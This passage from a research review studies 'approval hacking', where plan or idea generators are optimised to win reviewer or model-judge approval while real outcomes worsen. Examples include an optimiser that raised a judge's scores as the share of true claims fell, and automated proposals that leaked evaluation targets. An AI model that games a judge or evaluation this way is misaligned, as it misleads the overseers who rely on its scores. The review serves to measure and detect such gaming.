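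Other comparisons are mixed. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), the scores that a panel of models gave to 100 plans correlated with blind expert ratings at 0.74–0.82, depending on task complexity. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports a weaker match between simulated computer users and earlier findings about real ones, averaging 59 out of 100. The match was better for attitudes (66) than for behaviour (56), and approving a plan is closer to behaviour.

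Models' and people's approvals can correlate highly on ordinary plans even if the two have different weaknesses. A manager may be swayed by a bold forecast, and a model by a long list of risks. Training against the model would then fill the plans with lists of risks, and the experiment would measure a kind of approval hacking that doesn't work on managers. To check for this, an experimenter can mix failing plans that the model approved after training with failing plans from before training, and show them to people. If people approve both sets equally often, the generator has learned to fool only the model.

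## What happens when research proposals are carried out after reviewers have scored them?

Research proposals have real outcomes, so an experimenter doesn't need a simulator to score them. Experts routinely approve and reject proposals, and in some areas of AI research one person can carry one out within a few weeks. Like a launch plan, a proposal sets out steps for someone else to follow, but it is harder to decide what counts as success.

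### Forty-three proposals carried out by people

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the first large experiment of this kind. It reused proposals that reviewers had already scored for an earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). In that study, 49 researchers who work on language models each wrote one proposal, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, wrote others on the same seven topics, such as reducing social bias. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting a language model, which take little computing power to test. A model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

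For the execution study, Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers, who chose topics they knew and each received a randomly assigned proposal within those topics. Forty-three finished, 24 with an AI idea and 19 with a human one. Only one participant stopped because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out. Those who finished each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

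| Score (1–10) | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after | How much further the AI ideas fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness (expected, then shown) | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 1.35 |

Before execution, the AI ideas had a statistically significant lead over the human ideas on all four scores. After execution, all four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The human ideas then led on every score, but none of these final differences is significant when each idea counts once.

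Analyzing the scores by idea is more trustworthy than counting every review as a separate data point, because reviews of the same project aren't independent, just as repeated runs of the same plan aren't. When every review counts separately, the human ideas score significantly better on everything except novelty, but this isn't enough to show that the AI ideas turned out worse. The study does show that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones.

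### Why did the AI ideas fall further?

On effectiveness, the AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas and ended 0.66 points behind, so their scores fell 1.83 points further. Nearly two-thirds of that difference is the lead reviewers gave the AI ideas before the proposals were carried out. If both groups had ended level, the AI ideas would still have fallen 1.17 points further.

The reviewers probably had some shared reason to prefer the AI ideas, since one-off misjudgements should mostly cancel out over 24 ideas and a lead this large would rarely arise by chance. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, could in principle explain why the AI ideas' lead vanished. Si and colleagues reduced this problem by assigning ideas without regard to their scores. Carrying out only the best-rated ideas would have made it serious by bringing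 in the optimizer's curse.

Within each group, scores given before execution hardly predicted scores given after it. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement among AI ideas it was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended to become the less exciting papers. With 24 ideas, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant, and each idea had only about two reviews before execution, which would hide even a real relationship. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the reviewers were guessing or were moderately good at predicting results.

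A more interesting explanation is how the earlier study chose the AI ideas. For each topic, the system wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed. A model then compared these in pairs, and the top-ranked ones went to the reviewers. (For a second set, the first author ranked the ideas by hand.) Si and colleagues had picked the ranking model because, given one accepted and one rejected conference paper, it identified the accepted one 71% of the time. The AI ideas had therefore already been selected for resembling work that reviewers accept, while each human researcher had submitted a single idea.

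If the ranking model shares weaknesses with human reviewers, this selection may have produced approval hacking. The study can't show whether it did, because the two groups differ both in who wrote the ideas and in how much selection they had gone through. Adding a third group of AI ideas drawn at random from the 200 would separate these two effects. If the random ideas scored lower than the selected ones before execution but the same afterward, then selection had raised only reviewers' initial approval. Paying the executors cost roughly $2,700 per project, so 24 more projects would cost about $65,000, plus reviewing and computing.

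The executors made about three changes per proposal in both groups, for instance to the datasets or the models they tested. In six proposals, all of them AI ideas, they replaced the planned human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of these proposals planned to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's output, which a reviewer had praised as a possible major contribution. In the finished project a model did the rating, and a reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation.

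Leaving out all six ideas hardly affects the result, with the AI ideas' effectiveness falling by 1.92 points instead of 1.88. But the changes to these ideas are arguably part of the outcome, not a flaw in the experiment. For example, a launch plan may win approval by promising 500 demonstrations in shops, and the sales department may then find that it can only afford emails.

Reviewers also seem to judge finished work more strictly. Before execution, they often assumed that the method would work. Afterwards they could see the results and noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. The human ideas lost 0.63 points on the overall score too. If reviewers had been equally stricter with every paper, both groups would have fallen by the same amount, so general strictness can't explain why the drops differed. Stricter judging could still contribute if the AI proposals were strong in what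 reviewers look for in a proposal but weak in what they look for in a paper. That would be a real difference between winning approval and working, provided that the later reviewers were right.

### When the outcome is another review

The "outcome" in this study is itself a review score, so the later reviewers may have been wrong. On the effectiveness scale, 3 means that the method mostly does no better than existing ones and 5 means mixed results, and the final averages of 4.13 and 4.78 fall between the two. These ratings are better evidence than a prediction because they are based on measured results, but they also depend on which comparisons the executor chose and how the paper described them. Wording can affect scores a good deal, as in the experiment where a system raised the scores of finished papers without changing their numerical results, although the reviewers in that experiment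 were models.

A repeat of the study could reduce this problem by choosing one numerical measure of success for each proposal in advance, such as the improvement over a named method on a named dataset. Reviews would supplement that measure instead of replacing it.

The measured result of a proposal depends on how it is carried out as well as on the idea. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write many programs for the same ideas, making 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks that involve predicting a category from a table of data. In one comparison, they picked the idea with the best average over five programs and kept its best program. On new data, the kept programs beat the standard method by 0.48 and 0.80 percentage points in two set-ups, while newly written programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35 points. More than half of the apparent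 gain therefore came from the particular program rather than the idea, although a few tasks produced most of the difference between the kept and new programs, and on a typical task it was close to zero.

In the study with 43 researchers, each idea had a single executor, which is another possible reason why the early scores predicted so little.

### Hypotheses that anyone can look up

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the text preferred the untested version in ten pairs. Some of those rewrites may have been improvements, but nobody can tell whether the judge chose the better idea until someone carries the rewrites out.

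Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided this problem by using hypotheses that they could check in existing tables of results. One table, NAS-Bench-201, gives the accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks on three datasets. Each network has six connections, and each connection has one of five settings, such as a 3×3 convolution filter or "none", which removes the connection. The other table, HPOBench, covers 30,000 ways of configuring a different kind of network.

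A claim consists of an edit, a condition and a direction. For example, one claim is that setting connection 2 to a 3×3 convolution helps less when connection 0 is missing. To check it, Yang and Shi compare the average effect of the edit in two groups of networks:

d = average change in accuracy where the condition holds − average change where it does not

The edit applies to 12,500 networks, and connection 0 is missing in 2,500 of them. The example claim counts as true if d is −2 percentage points or lower on all three datasets. The values of d are −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57, so the claim is false, but it misses the threshold by only 0.07 points on one dataset. Of the 1,740 possible claims about this table, 198 (11%) are true.

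Plans often depend on claims like these, although the claims are not plans themselves. For example, a launch plan might be based on the assumption that a discount raises sales more in cities than in the countryside, and its results will be disappointing if that is wrong.

### What optimising for a judge did to the truth

Yang and Shi had Claude Opus 5.5 rate sets of claims for novelty and quality, for a total of up to 20. An optimiser, also running on an Opus model, then revised the instructions for producing claims over three rounds to raise this total. The final instructions have the generator play three roles, draft 20 claims and keep ten. Yang and Shi compared this method with simply asking for ten claims, with 24 new runs of each. The optimiser had worked only with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the generator and on NAS-Bench-201, but they also tested the final instructions with two other generators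 and on HPOBench.

| Table | Generator | Rise in the judge's score | Share of claims that are true | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 79% → 43% | 46% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.62 | 87% → 28% | 68% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.67 | 69% → 26% | 62% |
| HPOBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.42 | 82% → 43% | 48% |
| HPOBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.92 | 90% → 42% | 53% |
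| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | 0.46 | 89% → 35% | 61% |

The rises in the table come from a second round of judging, which covered all six combinations. Approval went up and truth went down in all six, while the judge stayed the same. This is the clearest case so far of approval hacking with something close to a research idea, although the reviewer was a model.

The optimiser wrote instructions that ban two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", which partly explains the loss. These are broadly the types that are most often true on NAS-Bench-201, where about 28% and 17% of all possible claims of these types are true, compared with 7% of the rest. Asking for surprising claims is therefore likely to produce fewer true ones, and part of the loss could be a reasonable trade-off for novelty.

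The evidence suggests that the gain in less obvious claims mostly did not make up for the loss in accuracy. On HPOBench, the optimised procedure produced only claims of the less obvious type, and 35–43% of them were true. When the same models simply listed ten claims, 80–96% of their claims of that type were true. Yang and Shi also counted the true claims that a panel of other models had thought unlikely, and this number fell in four of the six combinations. On NAS-Bench-201, the models had rarely proposed claims of the less obvious type before, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss there comes from the change of type and how much from worse claims.

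All these results come from one procedure and one run of the optimiser, and another run might have found a harmless way to raise the score. Yang and Shi also had GPT-6 Astra judge the same claims. It rated the optimised sets higher for novelty but lower for quality in all six combinations, and its total rose by at most 0.33. A second judge's scores would therefore have been some warning here, but only to someone who looked at quality separately.

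Human reviewers might have different weaknesses from either judge. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* compares models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 ratings by scientists, and no model's ratings correlate above 0.35 with the scientists'. Optimising against a human reviewer could do more or less damage than optimising against a model.

### A selection step that kept more true claims

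Another procedure from the same study had the opposite effect. To produce it, Yang and Shi scored the optimiser on how many claims were true but rated unlikely by a panel of other models. The procedure drafts 30 claims, then uses a separate request to ask the generator to keep ten that it rates at least 55% likely but expects other models to rate below 50%.

Yang and Shi measured the result by comparing the claims with the panel's expectations. They took the panel's probability for each claim and adjusted it to match how often such claims are true. They then calculated:

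R = sum over all claims of (T − π)

Here T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the adjusted probability. A true claim with a probability of 0.3 adds 0.7, and a false one subtracts 0.3. A positive total means more claims were true than the panel expected.

With Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, R averaged 2.87 per set of ten claims selected from a larger set of drafts, compared with 1.10 when Sonnet simply listed ten. The share of true claims rose slightly, from 79% to 83%. Selecting ten of the same drafts at random gave only 1.32, so most of the gain comes from how the claims were selected, not from writing more drafts. When Sonnet instead kept the claims it thought most likely to be true, the gain disappeared.

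The gain held up in new runs, but the evidence is narrow. Yang and Shi found this procedure by looking back over 19 evaluations, then confirmed it with one model on one table. About ten recurring claims account for most of the gain. The largest contribution comes from avoiding the false example about connection 2, which the panel gave a 97% probability. It is also unclear whether Sonnet followed its instructions, because in separate ratings it gave a probability of 55% or more to only 27% of the claims it had kept.

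Both procedures generate many claims and keep a few, so selection is not harmful in itself. An important difference is that the optimiser's score depended on whether the claims were true in one procedure and only on a judge's opinion in the other.

A score can be badly designed even if it accounts for whether claims are true. At first, the panel gave only the probability that an effect was higher under the condition. Yang and Shi treated the remainder as the probability that it was lower, although the remainder also included the chance of no effect, so no true claim in the "lower" direction could count as surprising. Under this score, three rounds of pre-registered tests, in which the researchers commit to their analysis before collecting the data, confirmed a benefit from letting Claude models see experimental results before proposing claims. After an outside audit, Yang and Shi corrected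 the score. Three of the four comparisons then went against the supposed benefit, and the fourth was inconclusive. Pre-registration stops experimenters from changing the rule for success to fit their results, but it doesn't correct a flawed rule.

### Letting models run the experiments

If each proposal takes a person 100 hours to carry out, an experimenter can't test hundreds of them. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had models do the work instead. A model proposed a change to a training program, a model wrote the code, and a computing cluster ran it. The two tasks were to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes and to improve a model's accuracy on mathematics problems. The system judged the proposals only by their measured results, and no reviewer scored them.

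Most proposals were not worth carrying out. On the mathematics task, the original program was 48.0% accurate. Proposals that ran successfully averaged between 44.4% and 48.4%, depending on the model and on whether they adjusted existing settings or changed the method. But the best proposal, from a search that kept building on earlier successes, reached 69.4%. A reviewer who could recognise the good proposals would therefore be very valuable, but approving a typical proposal would usually lower accuracy. The 69.4% is probably somewhat too high, because the search used the same problems to choose the winner and report its accuracy.

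Here too, the share of ideas that produced a valid result depended on which model carried them out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got valid results from 84% of its own ideas for the mathematics task, while GPT-5 got them from 42% of Sonnet's ideas.

Si, Yang and colleagues also trained a model on the measured results, which improved the average result but not the best one. For the language-model task, versions of two simple ideas rose from 51 of the 128 proposals per round at the start to 119 by the end. Proposals that failed to run received a reward of zero, so the reward strongly favored ideas that were easy to program.

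This complicates the use of an outcome-trained generator as a control. Such a generator isn't rewarded for impressing a reviewer, but it can adapt to the executor's limits. If that makes its plans less ambitious, a generator trained on approval may look more ambitious by comparison, even if approval training didn't make it so. The outcome check also had loopholes. During development, several proposals let the small language model see the words it was supposed to predict, so the researchers had to lock down the evaluation code.

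In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated proposing experiments from carrying them out more cleanly. They wrote eight AI research tasks and kept them unpublished. A person or model proposes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it and reports the result. The proposer can then design more experiments, within a limit of 40 hours of computing. The final score comes from test data that the proposer never sees.

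Twenty-four human experts worked on the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a proposer needs to reach a given score. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it proposed experiments to the coding agent and when one agent did everything, so separating the two roles seems to have had little effect on performance. This is encouraging for experiments on plan review, which need that separation.

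Nobody approves or rejects proposals in TasteVal, so its main result is about generating proposals, not reviewing them. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models can predict an experiment's score from its description and the earlier results from the same run, using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. Models this accurate would be useful reviewers, but nobody wrote these proposals to win a reviewer's approval.

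A small addition would turn this into a test of approval hacking. At each step, one model could write 64 proposals and a second model could predict their scores. The coding agent could then run one proposal picked at random, plus the proposal with the highest predicted score from each of three groups, containing 4, 16 and all 64 proposals.

### How far do research ideas resemble other plans?

The study with 43 researchers is closest to ordinary plan review because experts read a proposal without seeing any results, and someone else then had to carry it out on a limited budget. Proposals for marketing or public policy may well be overrated in the same way, particularly when they include expensive steps that the executor may drop. But the study covered only ideas for prompting language models, and its reviewers may be better or worse judges than managers.

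A research funder who supports 50 ideas may be happy if one works extremely well, so approving many that fail need not be a mistake. A company that can afford only one launch cares much more about that launch's chance of success. For research, recovery is therefore often a better measure than the false approval rate, and it may make sense to approve a risky idea that a cautious manager would rightly turn down.

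Novelty is also part of what reviewers want from research. Yang and Shi's optimiser raised the judge's score largely by avoiding obvious claims, which were more often true. A manager, however, has no reason to reject a launch plan for being obvious. Optimising against the judge would probably do less damage if it rated plans only by their expected sales, although the optimiser might then exploit another weakness, such as a tendency to overrate bold forecasts.

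In other ways, AI research is an unusually easy case. An experiment can return a result within hours, and the proposer can correct a mistake in the next one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the intermediate scores on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks neither drop is statistically significant. A launch takes a year, and competitors may respond to it. The plans most like these research ideas are small trials with a measurable result, such as a test of two advertisements or a change to a website. For those, a company could copy the design of the 43-researcher study almost unchanged and could add the group of randomly chosen AI plans that the study lacked.

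## Can approvals be scored later, as forecasts are?

In *delayed scoring*, a company writes down what its reviewers expect of a plan, carries the plan out and compares the outcome with what they expected. This works with real plans, human reviewers and real outcomes. It can be used for a year-long product launch, which can't be run in a sandbox and whose simulated result would depend on the simulator. The main drawbacks are the wait and the small number of results.

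### What to write down in advance

For the launch plans, the protocol would have six steps:

1. Save the exact text of each plan where nobody can edit it afterwards.
2. Save the evidence the reviewer had, such as market research and earlier sales figures.
3. Have the reviewer turn approval into a probability, for example a 70% chance that the launch, if the company carries it out, sells at least 50,000 units within twelve months.
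4. Fix the resolution rule: which sales figures count, how to treat returned goods, and what happens if the company cancels the launch.
5. Wait, then have someone who hasn't seen the probabilities decide whether the plan succeeded.
6. Score the probabilities.

The third step needs the words "if the company carries it out". Without them, a reviewer might give a good plan a low probability only because she expects the company to choose another one.

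The usual score is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the result:

Brier score = average of (P − Y)²

P is the probability, and Y is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a reviewer approves ten plans, gives each an 80% chance of success, and four succeed. The four successes contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the six failures 0.8² = 0.64 each, so the score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.40. She would have done better by answering 50% every time.

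If a plan's true chance of success is q, the expected score is (P − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is due to luck, which no reviewer can remove. The first term is smallest when P equals q, so a reviewer who wants a good score should give her honest probability. With q = 0.4 in the example, luck accounts for 0.24 of the expected score and overconfidence for 0.16. The approval-outcome gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

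If all ten plans had an 80% chance of success and their results were independent, the probability of four or fewer succeeding would be less than 1%. But launches in the same recession aren't independent. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster can exploit such correlations. Someone who guesses the winner of a close election and bases every political forecast on that guess will look brilliant about half the time. A company that compares reviewers should therefore use plans from different years and markets.

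### Three things a good score can mean

Manchuliantsau (2026), in *From Checker to Forecaster*, separates ranking, calibration and usefulness for decisions. A reviewer ranks well if the plans she rates higher succeed more often. She is calibrated if about 70% of the plans she gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. Her judgements are useful if acting on them leads to better results than the company would otherwise get.

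Suppose the same ten plans fall into two groups of five. Three plans succeed in the first group and one in the second. Each success earns $1 million, each failure loses $1 million, and the company carries out every plan that is given a probability of success above 50%.

| Probabilities given to the two groups | Brier score | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 0.40 | −$2 million |
| 90% and 70% | 0.37 | −$2 million |
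| 40% and 40% | 0.24 | $0 |
| 60% and 20% | 0.20 | +$1 million |

The reviewer who always answers 40% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the groups apart. The one who answers 90% and 70% ranks them correctly, but she is far too optimistic and has a worse Brier score. Even so, if the company could afford only five plans and chose the five she rated highest, it would earn $1 million.

Recalibration can correct a reviewer's optimism but not poor ranking. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate whether coding agents would succeed at 100 software tasks. Reviewers based on GPT-5.2-Codex read the finished code and gave it a 73% chance of working on average, but only 35% of the programs worked. A statistical correction cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the reviewers still rated a working program above a faulty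 one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked models for estimates before any work began, based only on the task and the existing code. In all three model families tested, these estimates ranked the tasks slightly better than later ones did, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that the agent could find a particular setting, then raised it to 82% after seeing a plausible program, which failed. If the differences are real, seeing a convincing proposal can make a reviewer more confident and less accurate, so it may be worth asking her for a probability both before and after she reads the plan.

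### A tournament with live business proposals

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, came closest to this protocol with business proposals. They picked 30 American technology projects, including a robot carpet cleaner and a travel app, that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a site where the public helps fund products in development. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page to about 500 words, without names or the amount raised so far. Over three days in late 2025, people and models predicted which projects would raise more. The researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the campaigns ended.

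Nineteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, compared every project with every other in both orders, so each model made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers recruited online made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without software. The last column of the table shows the money raised by a reviewer's five highest-ranked projects as a share of the money raised by the five most successful projects.

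| Reviewer | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

(The paper's introduction puts the best investor at roughly 60% of pairs, but its detailed results give 67%.)

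Gemini's lead over the managers is clear, but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was chosen as the best of nineteen models after the results were known, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates its score. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, though mostly the same models did well.

The managers ranked the projects poorly overall, but their five favourites accounted for most of the money. Two projects, a control ring for computer users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised $911,000 between them, or 78% of the top-five total, so the last column mostly shows whether a reviewer put both in their own top five. It is a reasonable measure for an investor who needs to find rare successes, but with only two such projects it is weak evidence of who would find the next ones.

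The tournament is at most a baseline for measuring approval hacking. It collected rankings rather than probabilities, so the approval-outcome gap can't be calculated. Nobody varied how hard the proposals had been optimised for the reviewers. The summaries also removed much of the original presentation, where persuasion might have had its effect.

### Why live questions are safer

Asking reviewers to judge old plans as if the results were still unknown would be much quicker than waiting for the results of live plans. But a model may have read about the old results in training, and a person may remember them. Live plans avoid this problem because, as *WorldCup Arena* (2026) points out in its test of six models on a football tournament in progress, a model can't recall an event that hasn't happened yet.

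Removing the answers from old questions is hard because the choice of questions can reveal them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a test run in 2025 uses only settled questions, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Plans have the same problem. A five-year business plan written in 2023 can have a final result by 2026 only if it ended early, probably because it failed.

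Search engines leak outcomes too. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes searches that were limited to pages from before a certain date but still returned later information, for example because someone had updated an old article. The leaked information substantially raised the measured accuracy of forecasts.

Even a vague memory of the result can make a model's forecast score much better. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats such a memory as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its value without the memory to the true result. This leaves 1 − w of the original error. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls by a share of 1 − (1 − w)². For example, a model that gives a successful plan a 40% chance without the memory scores 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the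 score falls to 0.09, a 75% reduction.

The usual check compares a model's accuracy on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work, because models legitimately know more about the period just before that date. Four of five leading models failed a version of the check even though every question was settled after their training data ended.

### Ventures with known fates

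Manchuliantsau's own test shows how hard leakage is to measure in a small sample. It used 21 start-ups from 2012–2014 that had gone through the accelerator Y Combinator, six of which had succeeded by the chosen definition. The main purpose was to try out RouteCast, a program that scores business plans from their steps, costs and chances of success, but a language model also judged the same ventures from descriptions of them as they were at the time.

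The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly picked success gets a higher score than a randomly picked failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.68 when names and other obvious clues were hidden, and 0.76 when they were left in. We would expect this gap if the model recognised some of the companies. But six successes and fifteen failures make only 90 pairs, so the gap amounts to ranking about seven or eight more pairs correctly. The 95% intervals, 0.42 to 0.90 and 0.52 to 0.94, largely overlap.

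Hiding the names may not have been enough either. The paper's case list has a recognition flag on four of the six successes but only two of the fifteen failures. Successful companies are better known, so anyone who recognises a company has a good clue that it succeeded.

RouteCast scored 0.76, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.98, so it may be no better than guessing. Manchuliantsau, who is developing a commercial version, presents the result as a feasibility test and plans a prospective study that will freeze the scores, then check the results after 30, 90 and 180 days.

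### Is a later publication a fair outcome?

Research ideas take even longer to resolve than start-ups, and most are never tried. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) therefore scored ideas by looking for similar papers published later. A Llama model wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half with access to papers from before June 2023 and half without. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published from June 2023 to December 2025. Each idea's score depended on the citations and venue of the most successful paper that closely resembled it, and ideas without a close match scored zero.

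A second model, Qwen3-32B, gave both groups of ideas almost the same overall rating, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. When scored against later publications, the group with access to papers did 2.5 times as well. Within that group, ideas the model had rated as more novel tended to score lower against later publications, with a correlation of −0.29. In the other group the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance.

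Part of the negative correlation is built into the measure, because a truly novel idea is by definition less likely to resemble what other people publish. The correlation therefore does not by itself show that the judge was fooled by ideas that only sounded original. A score of zero may mean that the idea was bad, that nobody tried it, or that the matching paper lay outside the ten topics. A high score may only mean that the idea belonged to a popular topic, where there are many papers to match and one of them is likely to be famous. The citations also belong to the matching paper, which may have done something quite different from what the idea proposed.

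There is also a leakage problem, because the Llama model's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period that was supposed to be the future. The model may therefore have been trained on some of the papers it was meant to predict. Jiang mistakenly treats these six months as a safety margin.

Matching is therefore a fair measure of whether an idea anticipated where a field was going, but not of whether the idea would have worked, which a reviewer of plans needs to know. The result still agrees with Yang and Shi, who could check every claim directly and found that optimising for a judge who values novelty produced fewer true claims.

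### Reviewers trained on results

Once enough outcomes exist, developers can use them to train a reviewer. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of published methods from public rankings of language-processing systems. They removed the results from the descriptions and trained small models to predict which method in each pair had scored higher. A model was shown each pair in both orders and had to pick the right method both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

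A trained model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% right, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. But the training and test methods came from the same years and the same field. On 705 pairs from other fields, from 2024 or later, the best trained versions of this model scored between 46% and 49%, about the same as GPT-5 at 46%. All the methods were also good enough to publish, so the test doesn't show whether the model could recognise a hopeless idea.

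Training a reviewer on results doesn't protect it from approval hacking. Most of the trained models favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs, and one sometimes justified its choice by calling a method more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Favouring newer methods is a useful shortcut among published methods, because the newer ones often do win, but a generator trained against such a reviewer could learn to make any idea sound recent.

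Current general models also have some skill at this without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then carried them out. They asked five models to predict each new score from the change and its code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they shared about half of their variation with the actual changes.

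Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For every point by which a score actually changed, Opus 5.5 had predicted 0.61 points on average. But a reviewer has to choose before the result is known, so the average result for a given prediction is more relevant. This is R² divided by the slope of 0.61, or 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80, so when Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one point, the actual improvement averages about 0.8 points. For the other four models, it averages roughly 0.6 to 0.7 points. Anyone who picked the ideas with the highest predictions would therefore get somewhat smaller improvements than predicted, as the optimizer's curse implies, even though nobody had optimized the ideas to impress these models.

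### From overconfidence to approval hacking

Overconfidence about approved plans can come from poor forecasting alone, even when there is only one plan to consider. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a harmful change with a true effect of −1. The estimate of that effect has an error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If someone accepts the change only when the estimate is above zero, the accepted estimates are too high by 1.53 on average.

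To detect approval hacking, the company would have to vary the selection pressure, for example by randomly choosing whether the generator writes one, four or sixteen plans for each launch. A first reviewer picks the best plan. A second reviewer, who doesn't know how many plans there were, reads only that one and gives the probability that will be scored. Her one-off errors can't have influenced the choice, so if her overconfidence grows with the number of candidates, that suggests a weakness she shares with the first reviewer.

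The figures in this table are invented to show the two patterns:

| Candidate plans | Second reviewer's average probability | Successes if errors are one-off | Successes if reviewers share a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 57% | 57% | 52% |
| 16 | 64% | 64% | 49% |

In the last column, overconfidence grows from zero to 15 percentage points while the plans get no better. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that much growth, a study would need about 175 launches at each of the two levels compared. Few companies launch that many products, but many run hundreds of small advertising campaigns or website changes a year. The same method can measure the effect of training by comparing plans from before and after the generator learned from approvals, instead of plans chosen from different numbers of candidates.

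One weakness worth looking for is overvaluing plans that omit steps, as RouteCast does. RouteCast values a plan by working through its steps, subtracting each step's cost and multiplying the value of what follows by the step's chance of success. Suppose a plan has two steps that each cost $1 million and succeed half the time, and success is worth $10 million. Its value is −1 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5 × 10) = $1 million. If the plan doesn't mention the second step, its value appears to be −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 million. Manchuliantsau found this flaw in internal testing and proposes checking plans for missing steps. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, and delayed scoring would reveal it, because the omitted step still has to succeed for the plan to work.

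No published study appears to have varied the selection pressure on a plan generator, recorded reviewers' probability estimates and then waited for real outcomes. The closest is *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, in which Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of two papers would receive more citations, then used that model to reward a generator of research ideas. Three other models preferred the trained generator's ideas to those it produced before training in 81.5% of comparisons.

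This rise in approval may reflect better ideas, but, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, nobody carried the ideas out. When they rewarded the generator using the same judge as it was before citation training, the figure was still 73.0%. So most of the gain didn't depend on the judge's citation training, and it may partly come from a style that many models rate highly. Carrying out a random sample of ideas from before and after the generator's training would help show whether the ideas improved.

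### Missing results, substitutes and changed plans

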